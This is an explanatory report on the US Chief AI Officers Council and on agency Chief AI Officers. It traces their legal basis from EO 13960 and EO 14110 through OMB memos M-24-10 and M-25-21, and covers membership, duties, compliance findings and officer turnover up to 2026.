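# The US Chief AI Officers Council: its creation under Executive Order 14110 and OMB Memorandum M-24-10

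## The laws and orders behind the council

The Chief AI Officers Council, or CAIO Council, is a body of senior officials through which US federal agencies coordinate their own use of artificial intelligence. President Joe Biden ordered its creation on 30 October 2023 in Section 10 of Executive Order 14110 (EO 14110), which covers the government's own use of AI. The rest of the order deals with other subjects, including private AI developers, visas and privacy. Harris and Jaikaran (2024), in *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress*, count more than 100 specific actions for over 50 federal entities in the order. Section 10 also required every agency to appoint a Chief AI Officer (CAIO) with primary responsibility for its use of AI, and required the White House budget office to write the rules those officers would apply. The budget office issued them on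 28 March 2024 as Memorandum M-24-10.

President Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, and OMB replaced M-24-10 that April, though the council and the officers continue under the new rules. Some of their duties are based on acts of Congress, while others were based only on a president's order.

### The offices and their instruments

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) is part of the Executive Office of the President. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Office of Management and Budget (OMB)* (2023), it prepares the president's annual budget proposal, oversees the executive agencies and helps steer the president's agenda. Congress has also given it numerous duties by statute. OMB directs agencies largely through written documents. The Congressional Research Service's *The Role of OMB in Budget Development* (2025) describes the circulars, memoranda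 and guidance that OMB sends to agency heads before they draw up their budget requests. Because OMB also reviews those requests, its memoranda have some influence beyond their legal force.

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) advises the president on science and technology but has no comparable control over agency budgets. In October 2022 it published the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, a nonbinding set of principles. Biden's order later took several of its safeguards from the blueprint.

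Many of the rules apply only to the "CFO Act agencies", the large agencies that Congress requires to have a chief financial officer. There were 24 when M-24-10 came out, including the cabinet departments, NASA and the Social Security Administration.

A statute binds agencies until Congress repeals it, a court strikes it down or it expires. An executive order is easier to undo. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021) explains that an order has legal effect only if it draws on the president's powers under Article II of the Constitution or on a power that Congress has delegated. The president who signed the order can revoke it, and later presidents generally can too. Congress can also cancel the legal effect of an order that rests on delegated power.

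An Office of Management and Budget (OMB) memorandum takes its force from the statutes and orders behind it, and OMB can withdraw it with another memorandum. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21), issued in April 2025, "rescinds and replaces" M-24-10. Outsiders also cannot enforce such a memorandum. OMB issued M-24-10 under the title *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*. In it, then OMB director Shalanda Young (2024) wrote that the memorandum governed only agencies' own use of AI and created no rights or obligations for the public.

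### Federal AI rules before 2023

The first government-wide rules on agency AI came during Trump's first term, in EO 13960, *Promoting the Use of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Government*, dated 3 December 2020. It set nine principles for agency AI: that it be lawful, purposeful, accurate, safe, understandable, traceable, regularly monitored, transparent and accountable. Two of the order's mechanisms reappear in all the later policies.

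One mechanism was the AI use case inventory, an annual list of an agency's current and planned uses of AI, excluding classified and sensitive ones. Agencies had to publish the list as far as practicable and check each use against the principles. Within 120 days of finishing the inventory, they had to have a plan to fix or retire any use that fell short. The other mechanism required each agency to name, within 30 days, one or more "responsible officials" to coordinate work on the principles. Biden's order later assigned this job to the Chief AI Officers, citing the exact subsection, which makes the responsible official of 2020 the CAIO's closest predecessor.

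Congress enacted the AI in Government Act on 27 December 2020. The notes to the U.S. Code's *Responsibility of Director* section reproduce the Act. Section 104 requires OMB to send every agency head a memorandum that informs policy on buying and using AI, recommends ways to remove barriers, identifies best practices against discriminatory effects, and includes a template for agency plans. Each agency then has 180 days to post either a plan for achieving consistency with the memorandum or a written determination that it does not use AI and does not expect to.

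The Act required OMB to issue the memorandum within 270 days of enactment, by September 2021, but set no penalty for lateness. OMB issued M-24-10 two and a half years after that deadline. The delay moved the end of the update cycle from 2033 to 2036, because OMB must update the memorandum within two years of issuing it and then every two years for another ten. Young also set 2036 as the end of the agencies' planning duty.

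The Advancing American AI Act followed on 23 December 2022. Its section 7225 made the inventory a statutory requirement for five years. OMB must require agencies to prepare and maintain one, share it with other agencies and make it public where practicable. The annual schedule still comes from the executive orders, since the Act does not set one. Section 7224 required OMB to consider the principles of EO 13960 when writing its guidance, and to develop a way to ensure that AI contracts protect privacy, civil rights and government data.

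| Duty | Legal source | When it lapses |
|---|---|---|
| OMB memorandum on agency AI, with updates every two years | AI in Government Act, section 104 | 2036, counting from M-24-10 |
| Public plan from each agency, or a statement that it uses no AI | AI in Government Act, section 104 | 2036, counting from M-24-10 |
| Inventory of AI uses | EO 13960; since 2022 also the Advancing American AI Act, section 7225 | Statutory duty ends around early 2028 |
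| Safeguards in AI contracts | Advancing American AI Act, section 7224(d) | 23 December 2027 |
| Interagency council, Chief AI Officers, governance boards | EO 14110, Section 10.1 | On revocation, which came in January 2025 |

Neither statute mentions Chief AI Officers or a council of them. The closest Congress came was a clause requiring OMB's memorandum to identify the responsibilities of the officials who manage AI. When Trump revoked EO 14110, the statutes still required OMB to issue a memorandum and agencies to publish their plans and inventories. They did not require the council or the officers, which continued because OMB's new memorandum kept them. Unless Congress extends the inventory requirement, the inventory may again depend on presidential policy after early 2028. The federal chief information officer, Clare Martorana, wrote on the CIO Council website in January 2025 that agencies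 had publicly reported more than 1,700 uses of AI for 2024.

The statutes also cover more agencies than the orders did. Both presidents' orders left out the independent regulatory agencies, such as the Securities and Exchange Commission. Congress included them in its definition of "agency" in both Acts, so OMB applied M-24-10 to them.

### The timetable and mandate in Section 10.1

Section 10.1 gave OMB 60 days from the order, until 29 December 2023, to convene the interagency council, chaired by OMB's director. OMB had 150 days from the order, until 28 March 2024, to issue guidance to agencies in coordination with OSTP and in consultation with the council. It issued the guidance on the last day. Within 60 days of the guidance, by 27 May 2024, agencies had to designate their Chief AI Officers, and each CFO Act agency had to create an AI Governance Board of senior officials to oversee its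 use of AI, or some equivalent.

Harris and Jaikaran, whose table gives these dates, list the Chief AI Officer requirement only under the CFO Act agencies. But the order's official text in the Federal Register, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), applies that requirement to "each agency" and limits only the requirements for boards and AI strategies to the CFO Act agencies.

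Section 10.1(b) fixed the contents of the guidance in advance, "to the extent appropriate and consistent with applicable law". OMB had to specify:

1. the requirement that each agency designate a Chief AI Officer;
2. the officers' roles, responsibilities, seniority, position and reporting structures;
3. the creation of AI Governance Boards or other mechanisms at CFO Act agencies;
4. minimum risk-management practices for uses of AI that affect people's rights or safety, including, where appropriate, public consultation, checks on data quality and discrimination, notice that AI is in use, continuous monitoring, and human consideration of adverse decisions;
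5. particular uses that agencies must presume to affect rights or safety;
6. recommendations for reducing barriers to responsible use, such as weak infrastructure, poor data, staffing and budget limits;
7. the requirement that CFO Act agencies develop AI strategies and pursue "high-impact AI use cases";
8. recommendations on testing, on labeling the output of generative AI, on safeguards against harmful output, and on buying AI, including independent evaluation of vendors' claims;
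9. requirements for public reporting on compliance.

The phrase "high-impact" in the seventh item changed meaning between the 2023 and 2025 documents. Biden's order used it for valuable projects that agencies should pursue, while M-25-21 uses it for the risk category that triggers safeguards.

Within 60 days of issuing the guidance, OMB also had to develop a method for tracking how ready agencies were to adopt AI and manage its risks. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards body, had 90 days from the same date to produce tools to support the minimum practices. By 24 September 2024, OMB had to develop an initial means of bringing AI contracts into line with the guidance. This would also serve the 2022 Act's contracting provision.

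### The draft memorandum and the public comments

OMB published a draft on 1 November 2023, two days after Biden signed the order, so it must have written most of the text before he signed. Young's draft, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, already had the main structure of the final text: a CAIO at every agency within 60 days, governance boards at the CFO Act agencies, compliance plans until 2036, annual inventories, and minimum practices for AI that affects rights or safety. The AI in Government Act requires OMB to release a draft for public comment.

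The Office of Management and Budget's *Request for Comments on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management* (2023) posed eight questions, including whether the role OMB had designed for Chief AI Officers was flexible enough for agencies of very different sizes, which uses of AI it should add to or remove from those presumed to affect safety or rights, and what agencies' inventories of AI uses should make public. Comments closed on 5 December, more than three weeks before the deadline for convening the council.

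OMB received 208 written submissions. (Some plain-text copies of its response show "2082", because the mark for footnote 2 runs into the number; footnotes 1 and 3 stand on either side of it.) The Office of Management and Budget's *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management* (2024), the response that came out with the final text, gives reasons for what changed:

- **The compliance deadline.** The draft gave agencies until 1 August 2024 to apply the minimum practices. Many commenters called this too aggressive, and some pointed out that OMB's separate action on AI contracts was not due until September. OMB moved the date to 1 December 2024.
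- **Waivers.** A CAIO could exempt a particular use of AI from one or more of the practices, and some commenters thought this left too much to one official's discretion. OMB kept the power but required the officer to certify every year that each waiver was still valid, and to publish a summary with the justification.
- **The lists of presumed uses.** After comments about facial recognition, OMB added the biometric identification of suspects, missing persons and victims, as well as one-to-many identification in public spaces. It also moved the lists to an appendix, where it could revise them more easily.

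OMB rejected requests to ban uses such as predictive policing and emotion recognition, saying its rules already addressed the concerns while leaving room for beneficial uses. It also declined to tie budget approvals to compliance, on the grounds that it had several ways to oversee agencies and that neither the statutes nor the orders specified that consequence. The memorandum therefore had no automatic penalty for noncompliance, much like the Act behind it.

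One commenter doubted that OMB had the statutory power to make agencies stop using AI that failed the safeguards. OMB cited both AI statutes and its older authority over federal information policy. The AI statutes seem to offer weak support for an order to stop. Section 104 covers informing, recommending and identifying best practices, while the passage OMB quoted from the 2022 Act, about addressing "any other issue or concern", is in a subsection that mostly concerns contracts and expires in December 2027. The older power to set binding policy on agencies' information technology seems a stronger basis. In a footnote to M-24-10, OMB also declared the memo's provisions severable, so that if a court blocked one, the rest would stand.

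### The exclusion of national security systems

Neither Section 10.1's guidance nor M-24-10 applies to AI that is part of a national security system. Federal law uses this term for systems used for intelligence, military command, weapons and similar functions. Biden's order left AI in these systems to a separate National Security Memorandum.

Several commenters wanted to change the exclusion for national security systems. They worried that an agency could shield a law enforcement or immigration tool by citing a trivial national security purpose, and they asked how the rules would treat systems with both security and civilian functions. OMB answered that the order required the exclusion, that the law limits which systems qualify, and that agencies should not apply the label lightly. OMB could not overrule the president, but the White House had chosen to include the exclusion in the order.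 Congress had made narrower exceptions in the Advancing American AI Act. It exempted the intelligence agencies from the Act and the Defense Department from the Act's inventory duty, but it did not exclude national security systems as a class.

The memorandum therefore still covered the Defense Department's other AI. The draft had asked the department to give OMB yearly totals for those uses, including how many affected rights or safety. In the final version, OMB required agencies to publish such totals, as well as report them to OMB, for uses they did not inventory individually.

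## The council's members, meetings and duties

Section 10.1(a) of Biden's order made the director of OMB the council's chair and the director of OSTP its vice chair. The members had to include the heads of the CFO Act agencies and the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the US intelligence agencies. The chair could add other agencies. The council was to coordinate the development and use of AI in agencies' programs and operations, except in national security systems, which included much of the intelligence agencies' AI.

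Agency heads did not have to attend in person, because their Chief AI Officers would represent them. But the council was due to meet three months before OMB's guidance, under which agencies would appoint those officers. The order's text in the Federal Register therefore required the head of any agency without a permanent officer to choose an official at Assistant Secretary level, or equivalent, to attend in the meantime. Presidential appointees usually hold that rank. The permanent officers could be more junior, because M-24-10 required only that those at CFO Act agencies hold a post in the Senior Executive Service, the layer of managers just below the top appointees, or its equivalent.

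### The first meeting and its date

OMB first convened the council on 12 December 2023, 17 days before the deadline, according to *OMB Kicks Off First Chief AI Officers Council Meeting* (2023), a notice from the law firm Akin dated the same day.

Some later accounts date the council's creation to 2024. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, cited the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, as reporting that OMB created and convened the council that year. The *2024 Impact Report* from the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer (OFCIO), OMB's technology policy office, also lists the council's establishment under 2024 in its timeline. Fiscal years do not explain the difference, because although fiscal year 2024 began in October 2023 and would include a December meeting, the timeline lists EO 14110, which Biden signed that October, under 2023.

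The two starting dates, December 2023 and 2024, probably refer to different events. In December 2023, OMB convened the interagency council that the order required, when agencies could still send stand-ins. In 2024, OMB issued M-24-10, agencies named their permanent officers under the memo, and the council took its intended form. December 2023 is the better starting date because Akin's notice gives the exact day, and a 2024 start would mean OMB had missed the order's deadline.

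Section 12 of the order created a separate body, the White House AI Council, which also first met on a Tuesday that December. According to The Hill's *Biden administration holds first White House AI council meeting* (2023), members at that meeting received a classified briefing on the international side of AI and discussed recruitment, safety tests for new models, risks such as fraud and discrimination, and the new AI Safety Institute at NIST. Much of that was outside the CAIO Council's remit. The White House AI Council coordinated agencies' work on all AI policy, including dealings with industry. The president's deputy chief of staff for policy chaired it, and its 28 other named members, who could send representatives, included the Secretary of State and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The directors of OMB and OSTP belonged to both councils.

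### The council's tasks under M-24-10

OFCIO reports that agency Chief AI Officers met at the White House in March 2024 to discuss the release of M-24-10 and how to carry it out. The deadline for designating officers was about two months away, so those present came from agencies that had designated theirs early.

In Section 4(e) of the memorandum, Young gave the reason for having a council: if agencies interpreted the AI rules in the same way, they would save effort and could share resources. OMB, working with OSTP, would use the council for at least four tasks:

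- **Templates.** Promoting shared templates and formats.
- **Lessons learned.** Sharing best practices on involving the public and affected communities, updating agency processes, removing barriers to AI, building a diverse workforce, and responding to AI incidents that may have harmed someone.
- **Technical resources.** Sharing tools and methods for the memorandum's risk management practices, such as testing and continuous monitoring.
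- **Exemplary uses.** Pointing out uses of AI that other agencies could adopt, especially ones that address large social problems.

The council's work on incidents could have had the most direct effect on the public. Without it, a department might learn only by chance that a tool it used had wrongly flagged people for fraud at another department. But Section 4(e) did not require agencies to report incidents to the council, so this work depended on what officers chose to tell each other.

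There is little evidence of what the council produced. Besides the March meeting, OFCIO's report describes one activity, in which officials used the council to examine overlaps among several agencies' uses of AI that the annual inventories had revealed. The report's AI chapter names no template, guide or tool that the council issued. It describes an AI training series for federal employees, for which more than 14,000 people registered in 2024, but that was a project of OMB, the General Services Administration (GSA) and several universities.

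Biden's order gave the council two further roles. One was to advise on M-24-10 itself, which OMB had to write "in consultation with" the council. The council first met a week after public comments on the draft had closed, so its members had only about 15 weeks to influence the revision. OMB also didn't have to follow their advice.

The other role was a seat on the AI and Technology Talent Task Force, which the White House set up to speed up and track the hiring of AI specialists. The council's representative served alongside the director of the government's personnel office and representatives of the councils for human resources and data officers. Biden gave the task force 45 days to convene and the council 60, so the task force's deadline could have passed before the council existed. OMB held the council's first meeting two days before that deadline.

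### Decisions outside the council's power

Neither the order nor M-24-10 let the council approve or stop an agency's use of AI, or exempt it from a safeguard. If an agency's fraud-detection model did not meet one of the minimum practices, for example, the agency's own Chief AI Officer could waive the practice with a written risk assessment, and had to tell OMB within 30 days. The agency could instead ask OMB, before 15 October 2024, for up to one more year to comply. Without a waiver or an extension, it had to stop using the model. The Chief AI Officer could also find that a use presumed to affect rights or safety did not in fact do so. The council had no part in any of these steps, and M-24-10 did not allow the officer to delegate the waiver or the finding.

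Members could still raise objections at meetings, which OMB chaired. OMB also received the reports on waivers and findings and reviewed the agencies' budgets, so an officer who wanted to stay on good terms with OMB had a reason to listen. That influence came from OMB's other powers, and OMB would have had it without the council. OFCIO's report credits the council with ensuring "coordination, harmonization, and accountability". Coordination and harmonization match the council's tasks, but it had no formal means of holding an agency to account.

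The Chief AI Officers Council's *About CAIOC* page now describes the council more modestly, calling it a "forum" and listing only coordination and resource sharing as its purposes.

### Revocation and re-creation

Trump revoked EO 14110, including its instruction to hold a council, on 20 January 2025. M-24-10 stayed in force for another ten weeks. During that time, the council's only basis was OMB's statement in the memorandum that it would coordinate agencies through a council, and the memorandum still cited the revoked order.

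On 3 April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21, which Trump's OMB director, Russell Vought, signed. The new memorandum called the council the "primary interagency body" for coordinating AI adoption and gave OMB 90 days, until 2 July, to convene it.

| | EO 14110 and M-24-10 | M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | OMB's director | OMB's director, or a senior OMB official whom the director designates |
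| Vice chair | OSTP's director | None specified |
| Members | Heads of the CFO Act agencies, with CAIOs representing them; the Director of National Intelligence; others the chair chooses | CAIOs of the CFO Act agencies; representatives of OSTP and the intelligence director's office; others the chair chooses |
| Templates, technical resources and exemplary uses | Promote and share them | Develop and promote them |
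| Lessons learned, including on AI incidents | Listed as a task | Not listed |
| End date | None | 3 April 2030, unless OMB's director decides otherwise |

Under M-25-21, the Chief AI Officers are members in their own right, whereas they previously represented their agencies' heads. OSTP no longer holds the vice chair. The council now has to develop templates and resources as well as share them. It also has to help agencies comply with the memorandum and to advance the principles for trustworthy AI from Trump's 2020 order. The most significant loss is the explicit task of sharing lessons from incidents that hurt people, though the officers can still discuss these incidents. Agencies still make the decisions on individual uses of AI, as they did under M-24-10.

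OMB's director can keep the council going past the date in its sunset clause without asking the president or Congress, and can abolish it earlier by replacing the memorandum.

On 23 July 2025, three weeks after the deadline for convening the council, the White House published its AI Action Plan. The plan recommended formalizing the council as the "primary venue for interagency coordination and collaboration on AI adoption", which was close to what OMB had already written in April. Under the plan, agencies would also use the council to work with six other federal councils, including those for privacy, statistics, data and human resources. That month, MeriTalk reported that the council's status was "somewhat unclear". Its searches found nothing current on the council's functions or members, the administration had announced no new meeting, and OMB did not answer the site's inquiry that day.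 OMB may have convened the council by 2 July without announcing it.

### The chair and members in 2026

By July 2026 the council had official web pages and a list of members. The pages give different titles for its chair, but Gregory Barbaccia held both posts. *About CAIOC* lists the chair as the Federal Chief Information Officer (Federal CIO), who heads OFCIO. The council's *Leadership & Members* page lists the chair as the "Federal Chief Artificial Intelligence Officer" but gives Barbaccia's title as Federal CIO. An OMB spokesman called him "Federal CIO and Chief AI Officer" when MeriTalk reported that he would step down on 31 August 2026.

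The Federal CIO chaired the council under Biden, although the order had assigned that role to OMB's director. OFCIO's 2024 report describes the council as "chaired by the Federal CIO", then Clare Martorana. *Government Use of AI*, an unofficial copy of a page from the Biden administration's AI website, also lists Martorana as chair, with Deirdre Mulligan as vice chair in place of OSTP's director, Arati Prabhakar. OMB later formalized this practice in M-25-21 by allowing a "designated senior official" to chair the council.

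The White House has picked Carter Farmer, the chief information officer of the Environmental Protection Agency, as the next Federal CIO, according to unnamed sources in FedScoop's *EPA CIO Carter Farmer picked to be the new federal CIO* (2026). OMB had not confirmed the choice when the article came out on 30 September. If Farmer takes only the CIO title, the council's two web pages will no longer refer to the same person.

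Farmer has spoken in favor of agencies reusing each other's AI work, which is a large part of the CAIO Council's purpose. In June 2026 he said there was "no need for you to go out there and be a trailblazer" on problems that other agencies had already solved many times. But he was describing reuse by the CIO Council, an older body for agencies' chief information officers. Agencies may appoint the same person as chief AI officer and chief information officer, so it can be hard to tell which council deserves the credit.

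The membership page lists 21 agencies, all of them CFO Act agencies, with the Defense Department under its new name, the Department of War. Biden's order required 24. The three missing agencies are the Small Business Administration, the Social Security Administration and the US Agency for International Development (USAID), which all had officers on the Biden-era page. USAID is missing because the Trump administration dismantled it in 2025 and moved its remaining programs to the State Department.

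The other two are harder to explain, because both agencies still exist and M-25-21 makes the Chief AI Officers of all CFO Act agencies members. Their Chief AI Officer posts may have been vacant, or the list may be incomplete. The list also leaves out OSTP and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, though the text above it describes both as members.

### Comparing the Biden and Trump councils

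In *From governance to execution in federal AI policy*, a 2026 study for the Brookings Institution, Denford, Dawson and Desouza compared the council's members under Presidents Biden and Trump. They identified 17 Biden-era and nine Trump-era members through Leadership Connect, a commercial directory of officials, and traced their careers using LinkedIn and government websites. They found that the Biden council had a broader mix of backgrounds, in policy, science, health, budgeting and law, while the Trump council had more people from cybersecurity, data and IT operations. They also found that 89% of the Trump-era members had come from a previous job in government, compared with 19% of the Biden-era members. They conclude that Biden's council was meant to bring in ideas from outside, while Trump's is meant to get AI working inside agencies.

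The 89% and 19% figures cannot support much of that conclusion. Denford and colleagues classified Biden-era members by their last role before joining the council but Trump-era members by their current role. Every agency representative on the council has a government job, so if the percentages use this classification, they would differ widely even if the two groups had identical careers.

Nine people are also too few to represent a council of at least 21 agencies well, and one of them is Secretary of State Marco Rubio, although M-25-21 gives the seat to a department's Chief AI Officer. The study counts Todd Conklin of the Treasury only as a Trump-era member, but he also appears on the Biden-era page. The 19% figure does not match any whole number of people out of 17. It does match three out of 16, so one person may have been left out of the calculation.

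Denford and colleagues' comparison of the policy documents is better supported. They call Biden's approach "governance-led adoption", in which agencies could expand their use of AI once they had inventories, reviews and safeguards in place. They call Trump's "adoption-led governance", which keeps the safeguards but mainly aims to deploy AI faster and remove obstacles. The changes to the council's duties fit this description, since OMB dropped public participation and incidents from the list and kept the tasks that help agencies copy each other's successful projects.

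They predict from this that agencies will move at more uneven speeds, and that the council will need to spread staff, methods and working examples to the slower ones. They cite AI contracts as evidence that the gap already exists. The Defense Department accounts for about $90 billion of a potential $91.8 billion in 2026, and only 28 of 441 federal agencies have any AI contracts. The prediction is plausible, but contract values are a poor measure of how well an agency can use AI. The Defense Department is far larger than other agencies, and some of its money probably pays for military systems that the council has no authority to coordinate.

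## The Chief AI Officers: appointment, powers and backgrounds

Agencies make their own decisions about particular uses of AI, and the Chief AI Officer makes the most important ones. OMB gave every agency head until 27 May 2024 to designate one of these officers. The rule also covered independent regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which Biden's order had left out. Young's memorandum exempted only a few bodies, including the GAO, the Federal Election Commission and contractor-run government laboratories.

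Some agencies already had a chief AI officer before M-24-10 was issued. *Who's in Charge of AI and SI at Top Federal Agencies*, a roster that the trade publication GovCIO Media updated in October 2026, dates the Agriculture Department's officer to 2023 and GSA's to November of that year. The FTC also had an officer from 2023, although Biden's order did not apply to it. M-24-10 required these agencies to consider whether their officer needed more authority or whether to appoint someone else. Every agency had to give OMB its officer's name and report any change or vacancy within 30 days.

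Young let the CFO Act agencies appoint officers from the Senior Executive Service or from two parallel senior tracks for scientists and other specialists, so an agency could choose a technical expert who did not manage a large staff. At other agencies, officers had to be at least GS-15, the top grade on the pay scale that covers most white-collar federal employees.

OMB required Chief AI Officers to have "the necessary skills, knowledge, training, and expertise" for the job, but did not specify a degree, certificate or length of experience. An agency could give the job to its chief information officer, chief data officer or a similar official, provided that person had "significant expertise in AI". At CFO Act agencies, a primary part of the officer's role also had to be AI specifically, not data or IT in general.

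### The 21 responsibilities

Young listed 21 responsibilities for the officers: ten on coordination, four on innovation and seven on risk.

In the coordinating role, the officer became the senior adviser on AI to the agency's head and took part in its top decision-making meetings. The officer also had to set up the agency's oversight of AI, keep the inventory of uses, write the compliance plan and represent the agency on the interagency council. Young let the officers advise the chief financial officer on the cost of carrying out the memorandum and on where to invest, but gave them no control over money.

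The innovation duties were to find worthwhile uses of AI, remove obstacles such as poor infrastructure or limited access to data, and help the agency share its code and data. Officers also had to advocate for the benefits of AI within the agency and to the public.

The officers' strongest powers came from their risk duties. They could exempt a use of AI from a safeguard, and they had to establish controls to keep their agency from using AI that did not comply with the rules. One such control was the "authorization to operate", the formal approval a federal information system needs before it goes live. The officer could help the officials who grant these approvals weigh the risks of AI, but those officials still made the decision.

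The list therefore made one person both the agency's main promoter of AI and the main check on it. An officer who spent a year persuading a department to adopt a tool might later have to shut it down. OMB may have thought this better than splitting the jobs, since an official responsible only for risk has little reason to approve anything. Combining them makes the officer's independence more important, particularly in decisions on waivers.

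### Governance boards, plans and strategies

Each CFO Act agency also had to convene an AI Governance Board by 27 May 2024. The deputy secretary, usually the department's second-ranking official, chaired it, and the Chief AI Officer was vice chair. The board gave a Chief AI Officer several levels down the hierarchy regular access to the deputy secretary, who could settle disputes such as one between the privacy office and a bureau that wanted to deploy a new model. The board had to meet at least twice a year, which is enough to set priorities but not to review individual uses of AI.

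The AI in Government Act required a compliance plan from every agency, due 180 days after M-24-10, on 24 September 2024. The memorandum also required each plan to cover how the agency would bring its existing AI principles into line with it.

CFO Act agencies had 365 days, until 28 March 2025, to produce a broader strategy for removing barriers to AI and getting better at using it. By then Trump had revoked Biden's order, and OMB replaced the memorandum six days after the strategies were due.

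### Who the first officers were

OMB said in May 2024 that all 24 CFO Act agencies had named their officers. *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (Wang, Suzgun and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough outside check. It is a white paper by researchers at Stanford and the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that studies how other agencies work. The researchers searched public sources on 266 agencies for each officer's name and background, read the compliance plans and fiscal year 2025 budget requests, and interviewed a group of officers anonymously. Their data end on 20 October 2024.

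All 24 CFO Act agencies had named an officer on an official website, as had nine of the 11 other agencies with 1,000 or more employees. Only 80 of all 266 agencies (30%) had done so. The others did not necessarily break the rule, because OMB required agencies to report the name to OMB but not to publish it.

Of the officers whose names were public, 89% already had another major job. Chief information officers made up 29% and chief data officers 15%. Only one agency had brought in someone from outside government, which casts more doubt on Denford and colleagues' finding that a low share of Biden-era council members came from government jobs. Wang and colleagues found that 45 of the 80 officers had technology experience outside government, but only a minority of those 45 had worked in fields focused on AI. That seems weak evidence of the "significant expertise in AI" that OMB required of officers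 with a second job, though people can also gain it inside government.

The results on compliance plans were better:

| Group | Published a plan or a statement of no AI use | On time |
|---|---|---|
| CFO Act agencies (24) | 24 | 19 |
| Other agencies with 1,000 or more employees (11) | 6 | 3 |
| All agencies studied (266) | 55 | Not given |

Wang and colleagues use a deadline of 27 September, three days after the 180-day period from the memorandum ended, so a few of the plans they count as on time may have been slightly late. They report that 30 of 35 large agencies published plans, whereas only five of 40 agencies published the plans required by a 2019 order. This is a real improvement, but the tasks differed because the 2019 plans concerned how agencies would regulate AI.

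Of the 42 agencies that filed full plans, 37 mentioned setting up an internal body to govern AI. At most 24 of those were CFO Act agencies, which were required to have one, so at least 13 agencies did this without being required to. The plans were weaker on generative AI. Twenty-five agencies reported writing internal guidance for it, 14 mentioned safeguards and oversight, and nine explained how these would work.

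About two-thirds of the agencies asked Congress for no money specifically for AI. Those that did ask requested an average of $270,000 to support their officer's work, which might pay for one senior executive with benefits. That average excludes the Defense Department, which sought $435 million for its Chief Digital and AI Officer, whose office both runs and oversees AI programs. Timing may partly explain why most agencies asked for little or nothing. The 2025 budget went to Congress in March 2024, the same month OMB issued M-24-10, so most agencies wrote their requests before seeing the final rules.

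### Officers with a second job

Wang and colleagues doubt that officers with another job can give AI governance enough priority. Jules Polonetsky, who was chief privacy officer at DoubleClick and AOL before founding the Future of Privacy Forum, said in Axios' *A chief privacy officer's view of CAIOs* (2024) that the roles "can just be for show" unless agencies give the officers proper tools, staff and authority. The budget requests suggest that few agencies planned to provide much staff.

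The role does, however, make one person answerable for AI. Before 2023, responsibility for a single system could fall to the heads of IT, data, privacy, procurement and civil rights, each of whom could reasonably think a problem was someone else's. An opinion piece in FedScoop, written after Trump's first AI orders of January 2025, argued for keeping the officers on these grounds, saying the role gives agencies cohesive leadership on AI.

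That argument supports having an officer but doesn't settle whether the officer should have another job. A better defense of dual roles is that a chief information officer already has a staff, a budget and a say over which systems go live, which a new official would have to fight for. Knowledge of the agency matters too. In Nextgov/FCW's *Industry's take on the chief artificial intelligence officer role* (2024), Jared Coyle, head of AI for the software company SAP in North America, warned against just hiring a data scientist for the job, since clever algorithms do little good if nobody in the organization can use them. "What you actually need are people who understand the business", Coyle said.

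A second job probably leaves an officer less time for AI but can add authority. A full-time officer would be a waste at an agency with three uses of AI. The objection to a second job is stronger at a department with hundreds of uses, where a Chief AI Officer who is also the chief information officer may have to check systems they bought. No one has compared how well agencies with full-time and part-time officers manage AI, and doing so would be difficult because only about nine of the 80 officers are full-time.

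The vague standard for expertise was a separate problem. *From Policy to Practice* (Petrosyan and Akinwumi, 2024), a review for the civil rights group National Fair Housing Alliance, compared the profiles of serving officers with the requirements of the role and proposed benchmarks for it. It recommends more transparency about the officers, criteria for judging candidates, continued training, priority for civil and human rights, and measures of success. Published criteria would at least let outsiders judge whether an agency had picked a qualified person or just given someone the title.

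### The role under M-25-21

OMB kept the Chief AI Officer role in April 2025. M-25-21 gave agency heads 60 days, until 2 June, to retain their officer or designate one. It gave the CFO Act agencies 90 days to convene their governance boards. Officers kept the power to waive safeguards.

New compliance plans and AI strategies were due by 30 September 2025, so the CFO Act agencies had to produce a second strategy about six months after their first.

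The larger change was in the officer's priorities. M-24-10 required officers to promote equity and inclusion in how the agency governed AI, look for uses that would advance "equitable outcomes", and carry out a duty from Biden's 2023 order on racial equity. OMB later dropped these tasks and put more weight on speeding up adoption. An officer still has the formal powers to slow down a risky project, but the new memorandum offers less support for defending that decision to colleagues.

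### Turnover since 2025

Few of the first officers remain. GovCIO Media's October 2026 roster covers 21 of the CFO Act agencies, and only the officers at Agriculture and GSA have a listed start date before 2025.

| Status in October 2026 | Agencies |
|---|---|
| Named officer | Agriculture, Commerce, Education, Environmental Protection Agency, GSA, Interior, Labor, Treasury, War (Defense) |
| Acting officer | Health and Human Services, NASA, National Science Foundation, Office of Personnel Management, State, Transportation, Veterans Affairs |
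| Unknown | Energy, Homeland Security, Housing and Urban Development, Justice, Social Security Administration |

One entry in the first group is doubtful. The Interior Department's compliance plan names Jay McMaster as its officer, but McMaster's LinkedIn profile lists a new title, AI systems architect, from February 2026. "Unknown" means that GovCIO Media could not identify an officer, so some of those posts may be filled. The Energy Department, for instance, has a deputy officer.

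When one official is both chief information officer and Chief AI Officer, a departure can leave it unclear who holds the AI post. Antoine McCord held both jobs at Homeland Security until August 2026, and Eric Sidle held both at Housing and Urban Development before moving to the Interior Department. Both departments found someone to run IT, but GovCIO Media could not tell whether the replacement had also taken over AI. An agency has to fill the IT post to keep its computers running, but it can more easily let the AI title lapse without anyone outside noticing.

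Some of this turnover is normal after a change of president, and the roster has no comparison with other senior officials. Still, an acting officer may find it harder to refuse a cabinet secretary who wants a system running quickly.

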